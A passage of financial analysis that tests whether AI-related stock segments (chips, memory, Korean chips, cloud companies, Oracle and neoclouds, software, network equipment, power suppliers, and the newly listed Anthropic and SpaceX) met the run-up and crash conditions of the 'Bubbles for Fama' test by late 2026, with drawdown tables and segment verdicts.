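Individual shares also rise and fall far more than industries do, so the same thresholds would catch many companies that had only a good year followed by a bad one. Greenwood's later paper with Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School, *Bubble Beliefs* (2025), studies single companies using stricter criteria. Powell (2026) sets out these criteria in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*, as does Klement in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*.

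| | Industry test | Greenwood and Stolborg's company criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 100% over two years, raw and net of market | 100% over one year |
| Further condition | Minimum five-year return | Positive return in the current month |
| Valuation | None | Price above 5 times sales or book value |
| Fall | At least 40% within two years | At least 50% within two years |

Book value is what a company's accounts show as belonging to its shareholders. Klement's summary has the shares doubling over both the last six months and the last twelve, while Powell's mentions only the last twelve. A share that doubles in six months and then halves returns to its price from six months before the peak.

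The valuation condition is easy for the best-known AI companies to meet. In January 2026, Powell put Nvidia at roughly 25 to 30 times sales and Palantir, a data-analysis company, at more than 125 times. The requirement that the stock price double is harder to meet. Nvidia did not qualify in mid-May 2026 because its stock had gained 66% over the previous year, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Greenwood and Stolborg found 5,306 of these boom-and-bust episodes among American shares between 1980 and 2023. At the peak, analysts forecast an average return of 52% over the following year, compared with 35% for the market as a whole, and only 7% of forecasts were negative. Three months before the peak, short sellers, who profit when a share falls, had bet against about 5% of the shares, less than in the average company. One reason is that short sellers have to borrow the shares, and borrowing them was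 expensive. About three-quarters of the companies lost half their value within a year of the peak, and the rest took longer.

The criteria include only episodes that ended in a crash, so the figures describe what people thought before a bust. They cannot show by themselves that optimism is a warning sign, since analysts may have been just as hopeful about booming shares that never crashed. The two economists therefore tested whether beliefs could predict which run-ups would end badly. According to Powell, when forecasts of long-term profit growth were one standard deviation higher, the chance of a 50% crash rose from 67% to 75%. Crashes are thus fairly common among single booming shares. Even the lower figure is well above the rate of about one half for industries, although a smaller fall counts as a crash for an industry.

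Writers also cite the paper when arguing about whether talk of an AI bubble is a good or bad sign. Fewer than 10% of news articles about the boom-and-bust companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued". Powell concludes that a lack of warnings is dangerous, and Klement concludes that widespread talk of a bubble makes an early crash unlikely. Lamont disagrees in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*. He points out that people argued openly about speculation in 1929 and 1999, and that Greenwood and Stolborg studied individual shares rather than the whole market. Newspapers can debate a technology bubble for years and hardly mention it in their articles about a single company such as Yahoo. AI in 2026 is a theme that spans several industries, so the history of whole-market booms is probably the better guide.

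## Chip and memory stocks measured against the test

Under the rules in "Bubbles for Fama", American chip stocks had not crashed by the end of November 2026, although they came close. On November 20 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed 42.5% below its June record, which counts as a burst bubble under the short version of the test. But the paper's method uses month-end values, and at the end of November the index was only about a third below its level at the end of June. Memory and storage shares fell further, but the segment has too few American companies to count as an industry. South Korean chip shares probably fell more than 40% too, but it is unclear when, or whether, they met the run-up condition.

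| | US chips | US memory and storage | South Korean chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year raw return | Over 100% in June 2024 and December 2025 | Over 100% for Micron in late 2025 | Not established |
| Market's two-year return | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Net-of-market return | Almost 200 points in June 2024, over 100 in December 2025 | Over 100 points for Micron in late 2025 | Not established |
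| Identification date | June 2024 or earlier | None, too few companies | Not established |
| Later high | June 22, 2026 | Differs by company | Mid-June 2026 |
| Largest month-end drawdown since June 2026 | About 33% | Nearly 50% for SanDisk | Not established |
| Largest drawdown in daily prices | 42.5% | 53% for Micron, 60% for Seagate | 41% for the whole market |
| Short version | Burst on November 20 | Burst, judging by company falls | Probably burst |
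| Paper's rules | No crash | Not testable | No verdict |

The market's return is missing for US chips because press reports of the two readings give only the industry's lead over the market.

### The chip index since June

The Philadelphia index set its record close of 14,634.72 on June 22, more than three months before the wider American market peaked. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index then lost 20.6% in July. *半导体“单边牛”崩塌* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that July was the index's worst month since October 2008 and left it 23% below its record. These figures imply that the index ended June at about 14,200, its highest month-end close of the year and therefore the starting point for measuring a drawdown from monthly closes.

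| Date in 2026 | Close | Below June 22 record | Below June month-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | about 14,200 | 3% | 0% |
| July 31 | about 11,300 | 23% | 21% |
| September 30 | 12,628.62 | 14% | 11% |
| October 30 | 10,688.80 | 27% | 25% |
| November 20 | 8,408.59 | 42.5% | 41% |
| November 24 | 8,832.50 | 39.6% | 38% |
| November 30 | 9,438.71 | 35.5% | about 33% |
| December 4 | 9,362.48 | 36% | 34% |

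If November had ended on Friday the 20th, the index would have been down more than 40% on the monthly measure too. Instead it rose 14.03% the following Monday, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. It then fell 7.88% on Tuesday, erasing about 64% of Monday's point gain (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*). That left it just under 40% below its record.

The estimate for the end of June could be off by about 100 points, but this doesn't affect the verdict. No month-end close can be higher than the record close, so the drawdown at the end of November was at most 35.5%. The index excludes dividends (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026), and counting them would make the drawdown slightly smaller.

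These closing prices are hard to reconcile with the fall of "nearly 40% since October" that Thompson reported for November 17. The index closed at 13,217.82 on October 6, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). Even the much lower close on November 20 was only 36% below that. A fall of about 40% fits better if measured from June.

The index continued to rebound in December, reaching 10,002.29 on December 3, but fell 6.4% the next day. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, links the drop to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target. For the drawdown to reach 40% at the end of December, the index would have to close at about 8,500 or lower, about 9% below its December 4 level.

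The index was still up on the year after falling 36% from its record. It had finished 2025 at 7,083.13, and its November 20 close was 19% above that.

### Giving Nvidia its full weight

The Philadelphia index caps Nvidia's weight, but the paper weights stocks by market value, which would make Nvidia perhaps 40% or 45% of an American chip portfolio. Nvidia lost 25.45% in November, more than twice the index's 11.7% loss, so a value-weighted portfolio probably lost more than the index.

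The portfolio probably still did not crash. If the other chip makers were down by about a third at the end of November, like the index, a 40% fall in the portfolio would have required Nvidia to be down about 50% if Nvidia's weight was 40%, or about 48% if its weight was 45%. Mackintosh put Nvidia 48% below its high around November 20, just before Huang's return lifted the shares. Nvidia also peaked in October and the index in June, so the portfolio fell less from its own high than this calculation suggests.

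Two large chip funds provide a partial check. Nvidia made up more than 19% of the VanEck Semiconductor ETF's assets at the end of September and about 6% of the iShares Semiconductor ETF's in early December. Ehsan's monthly figures imply that the VanEck fund lost 26% over October and November and the iShares fund lost 27%. The VanEck fund's larger Nvidia holding hurt it in November, but it had fallen less in October. Both funds give Nvidia less weight than the paper's method would, so a firm result still requires the Fama–French figures for November.

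Individual stocks often fell much further. Intel fell 64% and Qualcomm 42% from their highs to about November 22, according to Mackintosh's figures. Intel had its own shock on October 30, when it was down 28% by late morning, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). But Broadcom lost less than 1% in November.

### Which two-year window is open

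American chip stocks appear to have met the run-up condition in 2024. In late June, Hulbert's *Nvidia's rebound from its correction only makes the stock more dangerous* put the industry's two-year lead over the market at just under 200 percentage points, nearly twice the required lead, so chips had qualified by then and perhaps some months earlier.

If chip stocks qualified as a run-up in June 2024, the two-year window for a crash closed at the end of June 2026, eight days after the chip index set its record. If they qualified earlier, it closed sooner. Either way, the 20.6% slide in July and any later losses came too late to count toward a crash after that run-up.

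The selloff over US tariffs in April 2025 is the one obvious candidate for a crash inside that window. The worst of it came early in the month. On April 9 the index jumped 18.73% when President Trump paused most of the tariffs, and it fell 7.97% the next day, for a combined gain of about 9%. The month-end series misses the lowest prices, so chips probably did not crash under the paper's rules. The monthly returns for that spring would settle it.

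Hulbert had called a 40% fall within two years "nearly certain" for both Nvidia and the industry. Unless those returns show a crash in 2025, his forecast for the industry failed by a few months. He counts four of his five earlier forecasts based on the paper as successes, but three were about bitcoin and one was about Tesla, and neither is an industry. He counts the fifth, about an index of computer hardware and storage companies, as a failure because the index never fell more than 13.1% below its level when he wrote. The paper would have measured the fall from any later high instead.

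In December 2025, the investment research firm Ned Davis Research found that chip makers in the S&P 500 met all three parts of the run-up condition, with the five-year minimum set at 50% (Bloomberg, 2025). *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* (Rivas, 2025) gives their five-year return as 470%, which exceeds either version of the Greenwood–Shleifer–You minimum. The technology sector as a whole did not qualify, because its two-year lead over the S&P 500 had peaked at 69 points.

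Chip stocks can't have a new identification date within two years of the last one, so if they first qualified in June 2024, the next possible date is June 2026. A December 2025 date would put both the June high and the autumn fall inside an open window, but it could be right only for an index that hadn't qualified earlier. A capped index might not have, because Hulbert's figure probably depends heavily on Nvidia, which was itself more than 600 points ahead of the market.

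Whether chips qualified again in June 2026 depends heavily on how the stocks are weighted. The Philadelphia index doubled in the first half of 2026, so it beat the market by at least 100 points over two years if its gain in the previous 18 months was at least half the market's two-year return. If the market returned 40% over the two years, for example, the index needed a 20% gain between June 2024 and December 2025, and it may well have gained that much.

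Meeting the test was harder for a value-weighted portfolio, because Nvidia's shares rose relatively little in the 2026 boom. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) reports that they were down 32.7% for the year in late November. Combined with the 48% fall from the high that Mackintosh reports, this means Nvidia was never more than about 29% above its price at the end of 2025.

MSCI's weights and market values for its developed-country chip index imply that the index's total value grew by about 82% in the year to mid-2026, partly because companies joined it. If the market returned 40% over the two years to mid-2026, the index needed to return at least 32% in the year to mid-2025 to qualify. Chips may therefore have met the run-up condition again on the capped index but missed it on the value-weighted measure that the paper uses.

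The table shows how much the identification date matters, using the Philadelphia index.

| Latest identification date | Window closes | Highest month-end in the window so far | Fall by November 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, with no second run-up | June 2026 | Window closed | Does not count |
| December 2025, if chips had not qualified before | December 2027 | June 2026 | About 33% |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2026 | About 33% |
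| September 2026 | September 2028 | September 2026 | 25% |

There is no crash by the end of November under any of these dates, but the choice of date affects whether a later fall would count as one. With a June 2026 date, a 40% fall in chips would count if it was complete by June 2028. If no second run-up began, even a much deeper fall in December would not count.

The Fama–French portfolios are the best way to check the dates. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) used them to extend Greenwood, Shleifer and You's analysis through 2024, with nearly the same run-up condition, and found 48 booms. A chip run-up in 2024 would fall within that period, but the data end before the two-year window after it does.

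### Nvidia's own troubles

Some of November's losses had causes specific to Nvidia. Huang, its longtime chief executive, resigned while the company faced allegations about chips reaching China. Baker wrote that Nvidia had sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Chinese front companies and could face serious legal problems. He also called some of Huang's financing deals with customers questionable. Huang told a Senate hearing in December that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia then announced that it would miss the December 4 deadline for its quarterly report and expected to file by December 9.

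These troubles cannot explain most of the fall in chip shares. By October 30, before Huang resigned, the Philadelphia index had lost 27% from its record, about three-quarters of its total decline to the end of November. Nvidia was close to its high for part of that 27% drop, since its shares did not peak until October.

Nvidia's direct effect on the index in November was also limited. If Nvidia's weight was 12%, its 25.45% loss took about 3 percentage points off the index, and the other companies together still lost about 10%. If its weight was 6%, the others lost nearly 11%. Marvell, which makes networking chips for AI data centers, fell 26.21% that month, slightly more than Nvidia.

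The indirect effect was probably larger. The index rose 14.03% on the day of Huang's return. Nvidia made up 12% of the index, so its shares would have had to rise 117% that day to produce the gain alone. Other chip shares must have rallied as well, presumably because investors saw Nvidia's leadership as important to its suppliers, customers and rivals. The resignation may have pulled those shares down in the same way, so subtracting Nvidia from the index doesn't fully remove its influence.

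Other chip stocks also fell sharply the next day. Nvidia lost 5.86%, less than the index, while AMD fell nearly 9%, according to *美国半导体大跌，这轮AI泡沫要破裂了吗？* (2026), a column in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Analog Devices lost 17.37% after forecasting a lower profit margin, despite record quarterly results.

### Memory and storage

Memory and storage companies had some of the most extreme rises and falls of 2026. SanDisk, which makes flash memory, gained 858% in the first half of the year and then lost almost half its value in July, according to 金融界. Even then, it was worth roughly five times its value at the start of the year. By July 17, SanDisk and Micron had fallen the most that month among large American technology companies, according to 鉅亨網's *費半入熊市* (2026).

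Foreign memory makers weakened at about the same time. MacroBusiness' *Chugging into full AI bust* (2026) noted on July 3 that SK Hynix, SanDisk, Micron, Samsung and Japan's Kioxia were all losing momentum together, which made it harder to blame the slump on problems at any one company. Forced selling may have deepened it. The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had invested in SanDisk, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares in July to meet its lenders' demands.

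By about November 22, Micron was 53% below its high and Seagate, which makes hard drives, was down 60%. If the two peaked on the same day, a portfolio of both would have fallen between 53% and 60%, whatever their weights. If they peaked on different days, the portfolio could have fallen less than 40% only if its highest value was at least 22% below the sum of the two holdings' separate highs.

Micron fell another 11.01% on November 24. To end the month less than 40% below their highs, Micron would have had to rise about 28% from its November 22 level and Seagate 50%. The Philadelphia index gained 12% between November 20 and the end of the month, so unless the two stocks did much better than the index, both were still down more than 40% by then.

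There is also good evidence of a run-up, at least for Micron. Ned Davis Research found that Micron was one of seven chip makers that individually met the run-up criteria in late 2025. In a passage quoted by Sherwood News, the firm acknowledged that it was applying the definition to single stocks, although the original study was designed for industries.

Under the short version of the test, the memory and storage segment looks like a burst bubble, but the paper's rules can't be applied to it. They require ten companies, and the main American ones are Micron, SanDisk, Seagate and Western Digital. Adding Samsung, SK Hynix and Kioxia would bring the total to only seven, and the paper tests each country separately. SanDisk also had no two-year return to measure in June 2026, because Western Digital spun it off only in February 2025. Fama and French's classification would also split the group,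 with Micron among chip makers and Seagate among computer makers.

The collapse in memory shares therefore affects the paper's test only through the broader industries they belong to. Micron's fall is already counted in the chip industry's return, where Broadcom and others partly offset it.

### South Korea

South Korean chip shares peaked in mid-June, about six weeks before MacroBusiness' *Put a cork in the AI bubble. It's done* (2026) declared the boom over on July 30. The article said the bubble was in chips rather than in the large cloud companies that buy them, so it was an early claim that one segment had burst. The American chip index was only 23% below its record at the time, and by October 6 it had regained about 17%.

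SK Hynix, South Korea's second-largest chip maker, set off one of the first big falls when it said in June that it planned to slow its AI memory business. Korean shares plunged on June 23, the day after the American chip index set its record. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts at Capital Economics saw the resulting volatility as a sign of "excessive froth". They noted that such falls had previously happened only in bear markets, including those during the Asian financial crisis and the dot-com bust.

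Chip stocks fell steeply again in late July, in a selloff that spread from South Korean chip makers to Wall Street, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Major global selloff in chip stocks* (2026). On October 15 Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix each fell more than 10%, and the KOSPI fell just over 8%. Roberts estimated that the Korean market lost $900 billion over seven days. SK Hynix fell roughly another 10% on November 25, after the American selloff the day before.

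The KOSPI's 41% fall from its June peak is the best available guide to how far the chip makers' shares fell. If the other companies in the index fell less, as they seem to have done on October 15, the chip makers fell more than 41%. Chip stocks probably meet the crash requirement of the short version of the test, and they meet the full short version if they had also doubled beforehand.

Using month-end prices, as the paper does, could change the result. Fortune reported that the Korean market had fallen 10% from its peak by June 26. If it ended June at that level, and no earlier month-end was higher, a 41% fall from the peak would be a 34% fall from the highest month-end. The chip makers would then have to have fallen noticeably more than the market to reach 40%.

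Exchange rates could also change the result, because "Bubbles for Fama" measures foreign returns in dollars. If Korean chip shares fell 38% in won while the won lost 5% against the dollar, the loss in dollars would be about 41%. A stronger won would reduce the dollar loss.

The larger gap in the data is how far Korean technology shares outperformed the Korean market during the run-up. Reaching a verdict requires month-end total returns in dollars for both the Korean technology sector and the whole Korean market, going back at least five years. Those returns would also show whether the June peak fell inside an open window.

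## Cloud, software, power and newly listed AI stocks measured against the test

None of the other AI segments had clearly passed the whole test by the end of November 2026, and there is no firm evidence that any of them had met even the run-up condition as an industry. Oracle comes closest, because its shares more than tripled and then lost well over 40%, but it is only one company. CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud company, also fell far enough but has been listed for less than two years. The four largest cloud companies, software and network equipment probably met neither condition. Power suppliers may have met the run-up condition in 2024, but there is too little price evidence to tell.

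The American segments are all compared with the same market. The S&P 500 closed at 7,298.34 on November 27, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), and at 7,297.07 a week later, according to ABC Bourse's *USA* (2026). Both closes are about 20% above the index's level two years earlier, or roughly 23% with dividends. An industry therefore needed a two-year return of about 123% to meet the run-up condition at the end of November, and nearly 140% at the market's peak in early October.

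### Four possible results

Under Greenwood and colleagues' test, a segment has crashed only if it met the run-up condition and then the fall condition. A fall without an earlier run-up doesn't count.

A 40% fall on its own does not count because "Bubbles for Fama" studies what happens after a large rise. Of its 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash, a rate of 53%. Adding ten industries chosen because they had lost 40% without doubling first would add ten crashes. The rate would rise to 62% even though no more run-ups had ended badly. An industry can also lose 40% because its business has got worse. If AI agents take customers away from software companies, those companies' shares should fall, whether or not they were too expensive before.

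A fall also doesn't count if the industry had doubled but hadn't beaten the market by 100 percentage points.

An industry that has met the run-up condition and has not fallen 40% is undecided until its two-year window closes. Chip stocks may be in this position, depending on whether they qualified again in June 2026. An undecided industry can't yet be counted as a survivor, because the industries in the paper that crashed kept rising for an average of six months after they qualified.

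An industry that is 30% below its high reaches the crash threshold if it loses another 14% of its current value. If it climbs to a new high instead, the threshold rises too, so a peak of 150 instead of 100 moves the threshold from 60 to 90. An industry that is down 30% is much more likely to avoid a crash with two months left than with 20.

### The largest cloud companies

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are the biggest builders of AI data centers. Four companies are too few to count as an industry under the paper's rules, but their share prices allow a rough check using the short version of the test.

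In late October the market commentator Charlie Bilello posted a list of how far each was below its record high, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Far Each Major Asset Has Fallen From Its All-Time High* (2026) reproduced. The table combines his figures with Alphabet's one-day drop on October 29 and the losses Baker gives for the week to November 20.

| | Below record in late October | Later falls | Combined |
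|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Amazon | 14% | 7.4% | 20% |
| Meta | 19% | 12.6% | 29% |
| Alphabet | 22% | 12.6%, then 10.3% | 39% |

The combined figures are approximate because, apart from Alphabet's drop on October 29, they omit the three weeks of trading from October 26 to November 13, including the November 5 plunge. Alphabet may well have fallen more than 40% at some point, but the four together almost certainly did not. Their combined falls average 25%, so the group would have had to lose another 20% on the missing days to reach 40%. The S&P 500, in which these companies weigh heavily, lost only about 9% over the whole period, based on figures from Bilello and Mackintosh. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta then rose in the November 27 rebound, so their month-end drawdowns were probably smaller.

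Alphabet's fall on October 29 was also mostly specific to the company. It was the stock's worst day in more than 20 years, but four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose, according to the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

Alphabet's stock had probably doubled before it fell. The 12.6% drop erased more than $500 billion, which implies the company was worth about $4 trillion the day before. It was already about 22% below its record by then, so its peak value was around $5 trillion, compared with about $2 trillion in the fall of 2024. Whether it also beat the market by 100 percentage points depends on when it peaked.

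Microsoft's value probably had not doubled. The company was worth about $3 trillion in the fall of 2024, so doubling would have taken it past $6 trillion and above Nvidia, the country's largest company until the selloff. Microsoft was the largest of the four in 2024, so it had the most weight in their joint return. In July 2026, *Not so magnificent* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the Magnificent Seven, which include all four, were acquiring the nickname "lag seven". *Magnificent Seven Hit All Time High* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that the seven reached a record in September, but a group can set a record without beating the market by anywhere near 100 points.

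The four therefore probably met neither condition. Microsoft's year also shows why a sharp fall is weak evidence that a boom is over. The company lost a fifth of its value in June, but by late October it was only 5% below its record, so it must have gained at least 19% in between.

### Oracle and the AI cloud specialists

Oracle sells database software and has become a large builder of data centers, above all for OpenAI. In November, Mackintosh put its shares 60% below their high. The fall is larger when measured from the 2025 peak. Oracle closed at $101.19 on November 20, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak*. That was 60% below its 52-week high of $250.25 and 69% below its record close of $328.33 in September 2025.

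Oracle had also risen far enough before its fall. Its shares gained 227% from a low close of $100.31 in December 2023 to their record close 21 months later, while the S&P 500 gained about 40%. If Oracle were an industry, it would have qualified around September 2025, and its window would stay open until about September 2027, so the 2026 fall came in time. Using month-end prices doesn't change the result. Oracle ended September 2025 at about $280, so to be less than 40% down, it would have had to close November 2026 above $168, two-thirds above its November 20 price.

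Oracle on its own therefore met both conditions, and almost the whole rise since December 2023 disappeared. But this is only one company's result.

Ehsan argues that most of the damage is specific to Oracle, since the S&P 500 was still up 2.27% for the year on November 20. Oracle does have its own problems. It spent $5.4 billion more cash than it brought in last quarter, and it depends on OpenAI to pay for a five-year contract worth $300 billion. Baker points out that, unlike the larger cloud companies, it has no other hugely profitable business to support its building program. But the comparison with the S&P 500 can't separate trouble at Oracle from trouble across AI cloud computing, and the companies most like Oracle fell about as much as it did.

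Those companies, often called neoclouds, buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave's stock lost 44.8% in 2026 up to November 20, compared with 48.1% for Oracle's, and Baker says the other neoclouds had similar losses. CoreWeave and its rival Nebius each lost roughly half their value in about a month (Thoelcke, *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*, 2026). Part of that drop came on October 30, when CoreWeave fell 11% and Nebius 9% after Microsoft and Alphabet surprised investors with their spending plans (Moadel, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*, 2026). CoreWeave was down another 16.8%, at $50.75, during trading on November 12 (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75*, 2026), and down 12% with an hour of trading left on December 4 (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

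CoreWeave went public in March 2025, so it will have no two-year return until March 2027. It meets only the test's criterion for a fall in price. The paper's rules would exclude Nebius from an American industry because it is Dutch, and there are too few American neoclouds to reach the ten-company minimum.

Adding Oracle to the segment would not help much. Baker's and Ehsan's figures imply that Oracle was worth about $600 billion at the start of 2026 and CoreWeave about $45 billion. Oracle would make up 93% of a value-weighted portfolio of the two, so its return would almost entirely determine the segment's.

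### Software

The paper's software industry is broader than what most investors mean by software stocks. It includes Microsoft and Oracle, and probably also Alphabet and Meta, because Fama and French group most computer services with software. Companies that sell business software by subscription, such as Salesforce, are small by comparison.

Defined this way, the software industry probably did not crash. Microsoft and Alphabet would dominate it, and Microsoft was only modestly below its record. Oracle's collapse would barely affect the industry's overall performance, since on November 20 Oracle was worth $315 billion, less than a tenth of Alphabet's value before its October drop.

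Software is also unlikely to have had a run-up by the end of 2025. Ned Davis Research found that the American technology sector's two-year lead over the S&P 500 had peaked at 69 points, even though the chip makers within it led by more than 100. The rest of the sector, mainly software and hardware, must have led by less than 69. The sector excludes Alphabet and Meta, so the finding is only a guide to the software industry as the paper defines it. The Fama–French returns, which run to September 2026, would show whether software qualified before the selloff.

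Subscription software had its own slump much earlier in the year. Investors feared that AI agents would replace many of these products, and by late March Salesforce and ServiceNow had each lost about 30% in 2026, according to *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026). On October 30, Cloudflare dropped 12% and Snowflake 9%. These losses don't show that the group as a whole fell 40%. Even if it did, there is no sign that it had doubled first, so it would meet only the test's condition for a fall. These companies are also an odd choice for a test of AI enthusiasm, because AI was a threat to many of them.

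Palantir, by contrast, was only 8% below its record in late October. An "AI software" basket that includes Palantir but not Salesforce could look like an undecided boom, while one with Salesforce but not Palantir would look like a long slump.

### The two bubbles in Fortune's March article

In March, Rogelberg reported in Fortune that John Higgins of Capital Economics had claimed, partly because of the slump in subscription software, that one AI bubble had already burst and another was still growing. Higgins was describing two ways tech shares could be overpriced. Neither is a bubble in one segment, and neither fits the test.

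The bubble that had burst was in valuations. Higgins found that the price-earnings ratio for information technology and the rest of Big Tech had fallen since about October 2025 to its lowest level since the pandemic. Rogelberg gives its peak as nearly 75% in late 2024, compared with more than 150% for the technology sector in the early 2000s. These figures are probably premiums over the rest of the market, since an ordinary price-earnings ratio is not a percentage.

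Suppose a company earns $2 a share and its shares cost $100, or 50 times earnings. If earnings double to $4 and the price rises to $130, the shares cost 32.5 times earnings. The valuation has dropped by 35%, but shareholders have made 30%. By Higgins's measure the bubble is deflating, even though the share price, which the test uses, has risen. The American chip index doubled in the first half of 2026, during and after the months when Higgins considered the valuation bubble over.

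Higgins saw a growing bubble in earnings, which he called a rare kind of bubble. In such a bubble, shares can look reasonably priced relative to profits that are too high to last. He worried that demand for AI might disappoint, or that a weaker economy would reduce the profits of the companies selling it.

If that happened, the valuation measure could be misleading. When profits halve and the share price does not change, the price-earnings ratio doubles, so shares look more expensive just as the earnings bubble bursts. The test does not use earnings, so it would count such a collapse only if an industry had met the run-up condition and its shares then fell by 40%.

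Higgins may have been right about either bubble, but his argument doesn't show that AI shares had passed the Greenwood–Shleifer–You test by March. Even the two software companies in the article had fallen by about 30%, less than the test requires.

### Network equipment

AI data centers need switches, cables and optical parts to connect thousands of chips. Cisco, the best-known maker of network equipment, was 30% below its high around November 22, according to Mackintosh. At the end of 2000 it was 52% below its high, so on this measure it was one of the companies that held up better in 2026.

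One company's 30% fall is weak evidence about the suppliers that depend most on AI. Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centers and which Reuters called an AI beneficiary, rose in the November 27 rebound. A basket of such companies may have risen and fallen much more than Cisco, but anyone choosing that basket in late 2026 would be doing so with hindsight.

The paper's method puts Cisco in computer hardware, along with Apple, Dell and Seagate. Apple is by far the largest of these, and on November 18 it was the only Magnificent Seven stock near a record (Ehsan 2026, *Apple Is the Only Magnificent Seven Stock Near a Record*). If Apple makes up more than 60% of the industry and holds its value, the industry can't fall 40%, even if every other hardware company goes to zero. So hardware almost certainly had not crashed.

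It probably hadn't met the run-up condition either. To lift the industry that far, Apple would have needed a two-year return well above 100%, and the technology sector, which includes it, fell far short of the required lead in 2025. On this evidence, network equipment met neither condition, although the result might differ for a narrower group.

### Power and data-center suppliers

The companies that supply AI data centers with electricity, turbines and cooling equipment are spread across several old industries. The paper's classification would put power producers among the utilities and most equipment makers in machinery or electrical equipment. Those industries also contain many companies with little connection to AI, so the stocks of a few power producers could boom without the utilities industry as a whole coming close to doubling.

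A hand-picked group is more likely to have had a run-up. Vistra, a Texas power producer, more than tripled in 2024 as investors bet on demand from data centers. A portfolio of similar companies could have qualified by the end of that year. But Vistra was one of the best-performing large American stocks of 2024, so building a portfolio around it also relies on hindsight.

The result would depend heavily on when the group first qualified. If it qualified in December 2024, its window closes at the end of December 2026, and a fall would have to reach 40% by then to count as a crash. If it qualified in June 2024, the window closed before the autumn selloff began. Without month-end returns for a fixed list of companies, it is impossible to tell whether the segment crashed, survived or is still within its window.

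### Anthropic and SpaceX

Two of the most prominent AI companies in the selloff were new to the stock market. SpaceX listed in June 2026 after rebranding itself as both an AI and a rocket company, according to Landymore. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Huxiu. Landymore puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, so the offering sold around 5% of the company.

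The test can't yet be applied to SpaceX or Anthropic alone, even if a company is treated as an industry. Counting full months, SpaceX will have its first two-year return at the end of June 2028, and Anthropic at the end of November 2028. The test also sets a minimum five-year return, which can't be checked for either company until 2031. Even Greenwood and Stolborg's criteria for individual companies need a year of prices.

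SpaceX was nevertheless 35% below its record in late October, and it lost 8.4% in the week to November 20. Together these declines come to about 40%, not counting the three weeks in between. The test doesn't count this fall because there was no measurable run-up before it. Anthropic's month-end drawdown could not be measured as of December 4 because the stock had been through only one month-end, and the calculation needs at least two.

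Both can still affect an industry's result, since the paper counts new listings. A company that lists partway through November has no start-of-month value to weight it by, so Anthropic first counts in December. Neither its listing nor any gain or loss in its first days of trading affects the industry's return.

From then on it could affect the result. Suppose Anthropic joins an industry worth $10 trillion and makes up 13% of the new total. If it then loses 40% while the other stocks stay flat, the industry falls by 5%, which could push an industry already down 37% past the threshold. SpaceX might have the same effect in a different industry, since its main business is rockets and satellite internet, and a classification by main business would probably not place it with software or chips.

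In this test, an industry's return excludes a company's growth before it lists but includes its losses afterward. If much of an AI boom takes place in private markets, the test can therefore miss the rise and still pick up part of the fall. Anthropic reached a value of more than $1 trillion without adding to a run-up, and the money invested in its private competitors didn't add to one either. According to Huxiu's database, companies developing the most advanced models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $294 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, both in 2025 dollars.

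The listings may matter in another way, since Owen Lamont counts heavy share sales among his warning signs of a bubble, according to Lichtenberg.

### Verdicts by segment

The table uses prices up to December 4 and month-end results up to November 30. Results for single companies are labeled as such.

| | Largest cloud companies | Oracle and AI cloud | Software | Network equipment | Power and data-center suppliers |
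|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year raw return | Probably over 100% for Alphabet, under for Microsoft | Over 100% for Oracle in September 2025 | Not established | Not established | Over 100% for Vistra in 2024 |
| Market's two-year return | About 23% to November 2026 | About 40% during Oracle's 21-month rise | About 23% to November 2026 | About 23% to November 2026 | Not established for 2024 |
| Net-of-market return | Probably under 100 points | Over 100 points for Oracle | Probably under 100 points | Probably under 100 points for hardware | Over 100 points for Vistra |
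| Identification date | None, too few companies | None, too few companies | None found | None found | Possibly 2024 |
| Later high | Differs by company | September 2025 for Oracle | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Largest month-end drawdown | Probably under 40% | Over 40% for Oracle | Probably under 40% | Under 40% for hardware | Not established |
| Largest drawdown in daily prices | About 12% to 39%, by company | 69% for Oracle | Not established | 30% for Cisco | Not established |
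| Condition met | Probably neither | Both for Oracle, fall only for CoreWeave | Probably neither | Probably neither | Possibly the run-up, fall unknown |
| Short version | Not burst | Burst for Oracle alone | Probably not burst | Probably not burst | No verdict |
| Paper's rules | Not testable | Not testable | Probably no crash | No crash for hardware | No verdict |

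## What followed earlier industry run-ups, and how AI stocks compare

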